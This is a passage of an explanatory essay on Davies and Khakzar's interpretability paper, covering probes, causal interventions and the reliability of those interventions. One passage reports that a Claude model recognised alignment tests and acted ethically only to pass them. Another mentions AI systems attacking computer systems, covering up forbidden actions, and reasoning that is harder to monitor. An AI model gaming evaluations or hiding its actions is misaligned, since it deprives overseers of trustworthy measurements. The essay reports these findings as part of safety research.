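# Davies and Khakzar's "The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability"

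## What does the paper argue, and why did its authors think a new classification was needed?

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* is about how researchers study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. Adam Davies, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Ashkan Khakzar, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford, posted it online on 11 August 2024. It contains no new experiments. Davies and Khakzar compare their field with twentieth-century psychology and use the comparison to sort existing methods by what a researcher can learn from each.

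Khakzar announced "The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability" online as a "perspective paper", and Davies lists it as a preprint, separately from work that a journal or conference had accepted. Several of Khakzar's earlier papers are about explaining a network's individual outputs, while Davies had worked on altering what a language model represents to see whether its behavior changes. Much of the paper is about how these two kinds of work relate.

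### Why a network is a black box

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number and f can be as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero. During training, an automatic procedure sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error.

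A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list for that token, using more of the surrounding text. These lists are called embeddings, the numbers a network uses to encode an input, or part of one, at a given layer. The model uses the last layer's embeddings to predict the next token. Large language models are the main example of foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data without human labels and then use for many tasks. Language models can be trained without those labels because the text already contains the next token, so each prediction can be checked against it.

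Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, but Davies and Khakzar still call the network a black box. In their usage, a black box is a model whose operations a person cannot easily interpret by inspecting it, rather than one that is kept secret. All but the very simplest networks fit this definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the reason: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built. Developers set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

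It is hard to tell from a network's weights how it solves a problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Davies and Khakzar make the same point in general terms. One can always call the embeddings the representation and the whole run of arithmetic the algorithm. These labels are correct but useless, because they don't specify what the embeddings encode or what procedure the arithmetic carries out.

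Because a network's internal numbers are open, researchers can experiment on them. They can pause the network partway through its calculation, overwrite some of the values, let it finish and see how the output changes. This is called a causal intervention, and much of the work that Davies and Khakzar discuss depends on it.

### The thesis and its strength

The title refers to the "cognitive revolution" that displaced behaviorism in the 1960s. Behaviorism was the school of psychology that explained behavior by stimulus and response, without appeal to mental states. Davies and Khakzar argue that most research on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) still makes the behaviorist's assumption that studying a model's behavior is enough to know what it can do and what risks it carries.

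Within interpretability, Davies and Khakzar apply the comparison to two families of methods. Feature attribution identifies the parts of an input that mattered for an output. A saliency map, for example, shades the pixels in a photograph that most affected a classifier's output. Counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for the output to be different, as when a bank tells an applicant what income would have secured the loan. Both methods relate inputs to outputs without describing what happens inside the model.

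Here, "behaviorist" covers both people who judge models by their behavior alone and people who explain single outputs. The charge fits the second group less well, because only they were trying to see inside the model.

Davies and Khakzar explain why attribution caught on first, even though studies of what inner neurons respond to began at about the same time as saliency maps. The typical network of that period was a classifier, trained on labeled examples for one job, so researchers naturally asked why it chose a particular label. A foundation model has no single job. Researchers therefore began to ask what it had learned in training and what procedures it was running, whatever the task. On this account, researchers changed their questions because the models had changed, which is a more modest claim than that one school of thought refuted another.

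Davies and Khakzar describe the revolution as something that could happen, although their title suggests it already has. In the abstract, they call current methods "ripe to facilitate a transition", and in the introduction they write of a "potential" revolution. They also call the study of mechanisms and the explanation of behavior "complementary rather than competing", so the first would not replace the second. A hospital that relies on a network's diagnosis still needs to know why the network gave it, and a catalogue of what the network represents may not answer that question. The two kinds of work also share tools. Class Activation Mapping, an attribution method for images, uses the activity of neurons inside the network to show which regions of a picture the classifier relied on.

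### Two kinds of interpretation

The classification has two parts, one for representations and one for the algorithms that work on them. Cognitive scientists study both at the same level of David Marr's scheme for analyzing information-processing systems.

Semantic interpretation is finding out which properties a network represents and how they affect its behavior. For example, a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each word's part of speech from the model's embedding of that word. In "The cat meows for dinner", the probe should label "cat" a noun and "meows" a verb. If the probe does well on new sentences, the embeddings carry information about parts of speech. The model may not use that information, however, so the researcher also removes it from the embeddings while the model is running and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

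Algorithmic interpretation is finding out which operations a network performs on its representations and what algorithm those operations form. Suppose a model has read "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and must predict the next token. Researchers have found a circuit that handles cases like this one, where a circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that carries out a particular operation. It detects that "ley" followed an earlier "Durs" and makes "ley" more likely to come next. The same rule works for arbitrary tokens, so someone could understand the circuit fully without knowing whether the model represents "Dursley" as a surname, or as anything else. This is a fair reason to separate questions about a network's algorithms from questions about what it represents.

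The two kinds of interpretation are not independent, though. An operation has to be performed on something, so a full account of an algorithm would have to say what its inputs and intermediate results represent. Davies and Khakzar's definition reflects this by referring to operations "over representations", and they regard a framework that joins the two kinds as a goal not yet reached.

Davies and Khakzar classify the search for inputs that excite a single neuron, various kinds of probing, and sparse autoencoders as semantic interpretation. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite embeddings as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Davies and Khakzar classify circuit discovery as algorithmic interpretation.

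### What was wrong with the older labels

By 2024 researchers already called most of this work mechanistic interpretability. The usual definition compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled program from machine code into something a programmer could read. Davies and Khakzar accept that this describes the search for circuits well, but they find it much less clear how probing fits it. A person who trains a probe for parts of speech chooses the concept beforehand and then looks for it, whereas someone reverse-engineering a program doesn't decide in advance what its variables mean.

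The most widely cited account of interpretability, an older scheme by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, was no better. It divides the subject into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A transparent model, such as a decision tree, is one that a person can break down into comprehensible steps. Post-hoc explanations account for specific outputs of opaque models after the fact. Neural networks are opaque, so all work on them counts as post-hoc. But a researcher can map what a language model learned in training without explaining any particular output. Davies and Khakzar add, in an appendix, that several later revisions of Lipton's scheme left this mismatch in place. They have a point about how little the old category conveys. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still classifies mechanistic interpretability as "post-hoc" and "model-specific", which also describes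 many other methods.

Davies and Khakzar sort interpretability methods by what they study, whereas Sharkey and colleagues sort them by the direction of the inquiry. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, the researcher takes the network apart first and then asks what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for the part that corresponds to it. This division separates sparse autoencoders, which count as reverse engineering, from probes, which are concept-based. Davies and Khakzar group the two together as ways of studying representations. Their classification is more useful for understanding what a finding is about, while the one by Sharkey and colleagues is more useful to someone worried about missing a concept that no human thought to look for, since that risk belongs to concept-first methods.

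A few months after Davies and Khakzar, the philosopher David Chalmers drew a very similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He separates behavioral from mechanistic interpretability and divides the mechanistic kind into "algorithmic" and "representational". He goes further on the representational side, pointing out that knowing the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system does not tell us whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it holds that content as a goal or as a belief about the world. Davies and Khakzar's examples of semantic interpretation are nearly all single properties, such as a part of speech, an object category or a famous bridge. Their definition does not rule out whole propositions, but their classification does not draw attention to them.

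### A word with several meanings

Two months after Davies and Khakzar, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) took up the same confusion in *Mechanistic?* and traced it to a different cause. They distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network that help turn an input into an output. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are social. The word can refer to any work from one particular community or, more loosely, to all interpretability research, especially on language models.

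Their evidence is historical. Olah coined the term in 2020, when machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from those maps. This was a departure in computer vision, but language researchers had been publishing analyses of network internals since at least 2016, using probes, studies of single neurons and sometimes causal tests, and had run a popular workshop since 2018. When the mechanistic community turned to language models in 2021, it largely didn't engage with these researchers. Many of its members came from outside the field, drawn by worries about existential risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums. The resulting boundary could be odd. For example, one popular guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique.

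If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, probing had an uncertain place largely because of who had been doing it, and better definitions would not have settled the matter. This is a problem for Davies and Khakzar, who treat the issue as conceptual. The history does favor the social explanation, and the guide's verdict on activation patching is hard to explain in any other way. But there is still a technical question about whether probing is mechanistic in the strict sense. An ordinary probe is not, since it shows only that a property can be predicted from the embeddings. Causal probing, in which the researcher uses a probe to alter the property and measures the effect on the output, has a much better claim. The strict sense therefore separates some methods of semantic interpretation from others. Calling a result "semantic" identifies what it is about but leaves open whether anyone has shown that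 the model uses the property, which is presumably why Davies and Khakzar raise the issue of causation again for method after method.

Usage has not settled since. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability, but that people now often class it as mechanistic. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues put probing and mechanistic methods under separate headings in their overview of the field, but still covered probing at some length.

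### How later authors have used the paper

Later authors have mostly cited the paper in passing. Sharkey and colleagues list it among nine recent reviews, and again among earlier attempts to categorize interpretability, before setting out their own division. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it in half a sentence as a search for parallels with cognitive science, and cite it again with several other works for the analogy between networks and the brain. Their own taxonomy is based instead on the size of the component under study, the task, and whether the researcher observes the network or intervenes in it.

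*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a position paper whose title recalls a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It argues that interpretability researchers should test their findings against chance and randomized networks. It cites Davies and Khakzar for a "pragmatic approach to interpretability", which fits their paper only loosely. They ask for clearer distinctions and causal evidence, but do not argue that researchers should judge explanations by their usefulness.

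## Does the comparison with the cognitive revolution in psychology hold?

In 1957, when behaviorism still dominated American psychology, B. F. Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, a theory of language as stimulus and response. He argued that people learn to say a word in the presence of a stimulus because others have rewarded that response before, and that a psychologist who knows the stimuli and the history of rewards can explain what people say without mentioning ideas or meanings. Davies and Khakzar cite three lines of work that behaviorists could not accommodate: Noam Chomsky's on language, George Miller's on memory and Jerome Bruner's on concepts.

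In his 1959 review of Skinner's book, Chomsky discussed Skinner's example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly in response to some subtle property of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low. Skinner would then have to name a different property as the stimulus, and could pick it only after hearing the remark, so the theory could not predict what anyone would say. Speakers also produce and understand sentences that are new to them, which is hard to explain by past rewards and easier to explain if they have learned a grammar.

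Miller's 1956 paper reported that people can repeat back around seven items after one hearing, and that this limit depends surprisingly little on how much information each item carries. People who learn to regroup a string of 1s and 0s into larger numbers can therefore recall far more of the same string, because they encode it differently. Also in 1956, Bruner and two colleagues had people choose cards one at a time to discover which combination of shapes and colors the experimenter had in mind. The order of their choices revealed strategies, such as changing one attribute at a time, that are hard to describe without saying that the person has a hypothesis.

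These researchers collected the same sort of evidence as the behaviorists and did not look inside the brain. They disagreed with the behaviorists about what a theory may contain, arguing that nobody could explain the evidence without describing something internal. Chomsky compared calling psychology the science of behavior to calling physics the science of meter reading. Interpretability researchers can read and overwrite any number inside a network, so their position is more like that of a neuroscientist with unlimited electrodes than like Miller's or Bruner's.

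### How the "behaviorist" methods work

A made-up loan model is enough to show how feature attribution and counterfactual explanation work. Suppose a bank computes a score

s = 0.5 × income − 1.0 × debt − 10,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 16 scores 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, so the bank refuses. The simplest kind of feature attribution takes the derivative of the score with respect to each input. That gives +0.5 for income and −1.0 for debt, so an extra thousand of debt moves the score twice as far as an extra thousand of income.

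A basic saliency map comes from doing the same calculation on a photograph. The inputs are pixels, and s is the network's score for a label such as "dog". A program computes |∂s/∂xᵢ| for every pixel xᵢ and shades the pixels with large values. Unlike the bank's formula, a deep network is not linear, so these derivatives describe only how small changes to that photograph affect the score, and another photograph needs its own map.

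For a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for an input x′ that is close to the real input x but gets the desired result. One common way is to minimize d(x, x′) + λ(f(x′) − y′)², where d measures how far the input has moved, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and λ sets how much reaching that output matters. The refused applicant would have got the loan if they had owed 10 instead of 16, or if they had earned 52 instead of 40. Both statements are true, and which one the bank reports depends on whether whoever chose d made paying off 6 a smaller change than earning 12 more.

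### Whether the label fits

A natural objection is that these methods do use the network's internals. To compute the derivatives, the program has to work backward from the score to the pixels through every layer, using the weights.

The objection is weaker than it looks for plain gradients, because their saliency maps depend only on the network's behavior. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same derivatives everywhere, and so the same saliency maps, even if their internals are completely different. Access to the weights makes the map faster to compute, but someone without it could estimate the map by changing one pixel at a time slightly and measuring the change in the score. Integrated gradients, another method on Davies and Khakzar's list, also depends only on behavior. It adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, and its inventors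 required that networks with identical behavior get identical explanations.

The objection does hold for Grad-CAM, which is also on the list. Grad-CAM takes the activity of neurons in a late layer, weights it by its effect on the score for the chosen label, and lays the result over the photograph as a heat map. Two networks that behave identically can organize that layer differently and so produce different heat maps. Grad-CAM was developed from Class Activation Mapping, the method Davies and Khakzar use to show that the two kinds of work overlap. So they are sorting methods by the question a researcher wants answered (why did the model give this output?), not by where the evidence comes from. That is a reasonable way to sort them, but it is quite different from behaviorism. Skinner held that inner states had no place in an explanation of behavior, and a researcher can use saliency maps without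 believing anything similar.

The two also went wrong in different ways. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, recalls an experiment in which researchers set layers of a trained network to random values and found that the saliency maps barely changed, so the maps can't have been showing what the network learned. This result holds for some techniques, notably Guided Backpropagation, but plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did respond to the randomization. Scrambling a network's weights ruins its behavior as well as its internals, however, so an accurate account of the behavior alone should also have changed. The maps that failed were therefore bad descriptions of behavior. The comparison with Skinner needs evidence that behavior was the wrong thing to describe, and their failure doesn't provide it.

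### Whether psychology had a revolution

Some historians question whether psychology had a cognitive revolution. The textbook story borrows from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described revolutions as the replacement of one research framework by another. Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, checked the story against several models of scientific revolution and against what psychologists wrote at the time. He concluded that behaviorism and cognitive psychology both rose through rapid but continuous change. Mandler (2002), in *Origins of the cognitive (r)evolution*, describes the rise of cognitive psychology as largely a return to attitudes that predated behaviorism and had stayed "alive and well" outside the United States.

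Davies and Khakzar cite Mandler's article, the first item in their reference list, to support the claim that behaviorism was dominant in the 1950s. They do not mention the article's thesis.

The skeptics' view is still disputed. An overview in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists a citation analysis and a philosophical study that support Leahey, but also historians who think something important did change, whether or not it meets Kuhn's criteria. One of them, John Greenwood, argues that the theories changed when psychologists stopped defining their terms by measurement procedures and began to posit inner causes. Davies and Khakzar need this part of the history for their comparison, and it doesn't depend on calling the change a "revolution".

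Mandler's version fits interpretability better than the textbook one because, in both fields, an older interest came back into favor. Davies and Khakzar date the study of internals and the explanation of outputs to the same years. They cite one 2014 paper for both, once for coining the term "saliency maps" and once as early work on finding images that excite particular neurons. Language researchers were probing networks years before mechanistic interpretability became fashionable, much as European psychologists kept studying thought while Americans studied rats in mazes.

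The two fields changed for different reasons, however. Mandler says behaviorism gave way because it could not deal with central questions of human psychology. Human minds themselves did not change between 1950 and 1965. In Davies and Khakzar's account, interpretability changed because the networks did. A field that takes up new questions because it has a new object of study has not found its old answers to be mistaken, so it can learn less from the history of psychology.

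### Marr's three levels

Davies and Khakzar also borrow David Marr's 1982 framework from cognitive science. Marr, who studied vision, held that an information-processing system needs to be described at three levels. The computational theory specifies the system's goal as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system encodes those inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The level of implementation describes the physical or software medium that carries out the steps. For example, a cash register's goal is addition. It may represent prices in decimal or binary and add them digit by digit with carrying, and either gears or transistors can perform these steps.

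Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed had earlier applied the levels to machine learning in a different way, using the Deep Q-Network, a system that learns to choose actions from what it observes. They put the goal of maximizing reward at the top, the training algorithm in the middle, and the network's architecture and other software choices at the bottom. Davies and Khakzar reply that this describes how the network learns, not what it has learned. They are right, since the same description would fit an untrained network. Davies and Khakzar's own two categories, which apply to a trained network, both belong to the middle level.

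This leaves nobody assigned to the top level, although analysis at that level is useful. Researchers could recognize the Fourier strategy in the small network that learned modular addition because they knew exactly which function it computed. Nobody can write down a chatbot's function so precisely. Researchers can also use reasoning about goals to predict a model's behavior without examining its internals. For example, one would expect a model trained to predict likely text to do worse on problems whose correct answer is an unlikely string of words.

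The bottom level, implementation, is harder to leave out than the classification suggests. Circuits are parts of the network, so a claim that a circuit carries out an algorithm is partly a claim about implementation. It is also unclear what the bottom level is. A chip designer sees the network's arithmetic as the algorithm that the chip implements, while an interpretability researcher sees the same arithmetic as the implementation of an algorithm still to be found. Marr's scheme allows both views, but researchers have to choose one to determine what counts as a finding about the middle level, the algorithm.

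The organizers of *CogInterp*, a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, draw the comparison differently from Davies and Khakzar. They want to describe cognitive processes at a level between behavioral evaluation and mechanistic interpretability, just as cognitive science describes what lies between behavior and neurons. Mechanistic interpretability then corresponds to neuroscience, and the counterpart of cognitive psychology has yet to be built. The organizers also say that cognitive scientists routinely infer hidden processes from observable behavior. That fairly describes what Miller and Bruner did, so the workshop's comparison fits the history better, although Davies and Khakzar made theirs first.

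### The case for behavior

Neuroscientists have also argued about this. In "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues complained that their field had prioritized new tools for recording and manipulating neurons over careful study of what animals do. Intervening on a group of neurons can show that they matter for a behavior without explaining how the behavior works.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, extend the complaint to language models. They criticize research that looks inside a model for states resembling beliefs, desires or intentions, typically by matching a representation, an embedding direction or a circuit to one of those everyday categories. They consider such methods too fragile to support the conclusions people want to draw from them. They propose "ecologically sensitive behavioral analyses"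 instead, which combine mechanistic tools with severe tests of behavior across a range of contexts. A severe test is one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. For example, if a model really held some belief, signs of it should appear in many kinds of conversation, not only in the prompts that the researcher used to find it.

The argument has more force against some of the work Davies and Khakzar describe. A claim that embeddings encode part of speech doesn't involve belief and relies on little folk psychology that could be wrong. The risk is greater when someone goes from "this direction is active when the model gives false answers" to "the model is lying". Friedman and Duede also want to keep the mechanistic tools, so they don't contradict Davies and Khakzar's statement that the two approaches are complementary. They differ in treating behavior as the foundation, which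 Davies and Khakzar leave unspecified.

A good example of what can go wrong with that foundation came in late 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and measured a misbehavior rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, roughly "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference from its activity while the model ran, a technique called steering. The misbehavior rate rose to about 8%.

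Friedman and Duede could answer that the tests were not ecologically sensitive enough, and that more realistic ones would have caught the problem. They may be right, but the DeepMind researchers expect it to be very hard, at least in the long run, to build test scenarios realistic enough to fool capable models. The episode doesn't show that internal methods are enough on their own either, because the 8% is itself a measurement of behavior. The DeepMind team also warns that researchers must check that such a change reflects the model's awareness of the test and is not a side effect of the intervention. Here an internal method repaired a behavioral test, which clearly supports Davies and Khakzar's view that the two kinds of method are complementary.

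### Whether the field moved as the paper expected

Nine months after their paper appeared, a commentary in AI Frontiers urged researchers to scale down mechanistic interpretability. Its author compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a person can hold about a paragraph in mind, so the author argues that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious objection to explaining a whole model but a weaker one to explaining a single operation, because the rule about repeated tokens that completes "Petunia Durs" fits in one sentence and covers tokens the researchers never tried. The commentary's evidence is more troubling than its analogy. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla,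 a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The commentary still supports studying a model's internals. It recommends looking at representations spread across many neurons, which can also be used to steer the model. In Davies and Khakzar's terms, this is semantic interpretation. But they also class sparse autoencoders as semantic, and the commentary is as dismissive of those as it is of their other category. It therefore favors only part of semantic interpretation.

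DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related position. In the December 2025 post, they announced that they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They were disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including their own, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps. Networks also tend to compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes causal interventions harder to interpret. The team now picks a practical problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. A Google DeepMind companion post adds that interpretability can be useful without near-complete understanding. Complete reverse-engineering remains "one bet among several", and the team thinks it should also be judged by results on tasks.

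In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, the team's leader, Nanda, blames the way they used to measure progress. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, and he doubts that they learned much from it. They learned more once they asked what the technique could do. Some of the tasks they now favor would have looked familiar to Bruner. One is to test a claim about the inside of a model by finding the smallest change to a prompt that alters the model's behavior in a way the researcher has predicted.

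Some researchers have not scaled back their ambitions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks are far more legible than he and most of the field had believed, and that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability is therefore better. He presents this as a working hypothesis, based on many months of studying individual neurons.

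Anthropic's team has nevertheless moved in DeepMind's direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". One reason is that watching behavior is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Khakzar argued in 2024 that studying behavior would not be enough to understand a model's risks, and that concern now shapes Anthropic's research plans.

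Davies and Khakzar's account of which questions would matter has held up less well. They described the field as moving from asking why a model gave a particular output to asking what it had learned in general. Lindsey's other main reason for the change is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know why a particular model acted as it did in a particular incident. Davies and Khakzar classed that question as behaviorist, but Anthropic's researchers are now trying to answer it by looking inside the model.

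## How can researchers tell what a network represents?

In the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", [MASK] marks a hidden word that a language model has to fill in. The model should prefer "opens" to "open", because "boy" is singular, even though the nearer noun, "keys", is plural. It could do this by representing the subject's number somewhere in its embeddings. Davies and Khakzar describe four families of methods for finding out whether a model represents a property like this. Each family addresses a weakness of the one before it, but none has made the earlier ones obsolete.

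### Finding what excites a neuron

The simplest approach is to look for a single neuron that tracks a given property. A researcher picks a neuron, runs many inputs through the network and looks at what the inputs that activate it most have in common. With images, a program can also start from a blank or random picture and adjust the pixels to increase the neuron's activity. Davies and Khakzar compare the kind of neuron researchers hope to find to the "gnostic cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that fires only for one specific concept, such as a person's grandmother.

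Large models have millions of neurons, and researchers have no agreed way to choose which to examine. A more basic problem is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A concept can also involve many neurons, none of which tracks it alone.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of embeddings. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three features. If only the second feature is active, measuring the embedding along the first feature's direction gives −0.5, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes this false signal. But if the second and third features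 are active together, the embedding is (−1, 0), and measuring it along either feature's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. Real layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Training a probe

A probe uses the whole embedding, so the researcher does not have to guess which neurons matter. For the example sentence, the researcher would train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, using the model's embedding of the hidden word. A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b from the numbers in the embedding and classifies the subject as singular if the result is positive.

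This works only if the two kinds of embedding fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A model could encode the property in another way, for example by giving two numbers the same sign for singular subjects and opposite signs for plural ones. No linear probe could detect that code, but a small neural network used as a probe could. Networks are highly nonlinear, so there is good reason to expect some codes of this kind, especially in the earlier layers. But in the last layer, the model has to make the information it needs for its output linearly separable.

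A powerful probe may learn the task itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of a photo-captioning system in which developers attach a language model to an image network and train only the language model. If researchers treated the language model as a probe, its success would lead them to the absurd conclusion that the image network represents English sentences. Researchers commonly check for this problem by training the same probe on meaningless labels, such as a random tag for each word. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence that the network represents that property.

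Researchers also have to choose which property to probe for. Early studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, probed it for the categories of traditional language processing and found surface features in the first layers, then grammar, then meaning. Davies and Khakzar argue that nothing guarantees these are the properties that matter most to the model. Even when researchers choose the right property, a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses it, for example whether it uses the subject's number to choose "opens" rather than "open".

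### Changing what the model represents

Causal probing tests whether a model uses the information encoded in its embeddings. For example, a researcher could change an embedding that encodes a singular subject so that it encodes a plural one. If the model relies on the subject's number to choose the verb, its prediction should change from "opens" to "open".

The result is informative only if the intervention fully changed the subject's number and left everything else alone. Davies and Khakzar call these requirements completeness and selectivity. Earlier experiments had given reasons to doubt both. After removing a property from one layer, researchers could often still predict it from a later layer, and other interventions damaged properties that nobody had meant to change.

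In the same month as the perspective paper, Davies and three colleagues posted a way to measure the problem in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby et al., 2024), which was published in December 2025. They tested six interventions on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences in which the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. The interventions targeted whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and were meant to leave alone whether another noun just before the verb ("keys") was singular or plural.

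To measure each intervention's effect, they trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, on sentences that the intervention methods had never used. They balanced those sentences so that one noun's grammatical number did not predict the other's. In BERT's final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

For an intervention that swaps one value for another, completeness is

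c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*),

where P̂ is the validation probe's probability for each value after the intervention, P* is the intended result (plural with probability 1), and δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. For an intervention that removes the property, the intended result is an even split between singular and plural, and the formula rescales the distance so that scores still run from 0 to 1. Selectivity measures how little the validation probe's answer about "keys" changes, also from 0 to 1.

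Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity). For a method called INLP, reliability is 2 × 0.3308 × 0.7792 ÷ 1.11, or 0.464, while an ordinary average would be 0.555. This strictness matters because an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, so an ordinary average would give it at least 0.5.

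These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | swaps the value, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
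| INLP | removes the property, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | removes the property, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers. INLP trains a linear probe, deletes the part of the embedding that lies along the probe's direction, and repeats this with new probes. AlterRep pushes that part of the embedding to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of deleting it. FGSM shifts every number in the embedding by the same small amount, up or down, whichever makes a nonlinear probe more likely to predict "plural".

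Canby and colleagues suggest that deleting a property does much worse than swapping it because deletion produces unnatural embeddings. If one swaps the subject's number, the new embedding corresponds to a real sentence, "the boys with the keys open the door". No English sentence has a subject with no number at all, so an embedding without one is unlike anything the model or the validation probe has processed. This explanation is plausible, but it also makes the low scores harder to interpret. A probe can give confident but unfounded answers about unfamiliar inputs, so some of the apparent incomplete removal may be measurement error. The validation probes were also nonlinear, while INLP and RLACE remove only linear information. With linear validation probes, both methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

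The ranking changed from layer to layer. In the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, the three nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and AlterRep led only in the last three. FGSM and PGD achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity of any method in any layer, in layer 4. BERT may therefore encode the subject's number nonlinearly at first and linearly later. If so, studies that find linear codes in a model's last layer may not apply to earlier layers.

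More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's behavior more. Without intervention, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most settings. This is the predicted change from "opens" to "open", but Canby and colleagues measured it only in the final layer, just before BERT uses the hidden word's embedding to make a prediction. At that point, it is hard to tell "the subject is plural" apart from "the next verb should be plural".

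The experiment covers one small, old model and one grammatical task. It checks for side effects on only one property, so an intervention could destroy BERT's representation of tense, for example, and still get a perfect selectivity score. The measures apply to any model or property, and Canby and colleagues hope that others will use them on larger models. Even a perfect intervention would not show whether changing a different property would have had the same effect. The next section discusses this problem, called the Rashomon effect.

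### Learning a dictionary of features

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders do not need anyone to choose a property first. An autoencoder of this kind turns an embedding x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from z. A standard version trains by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

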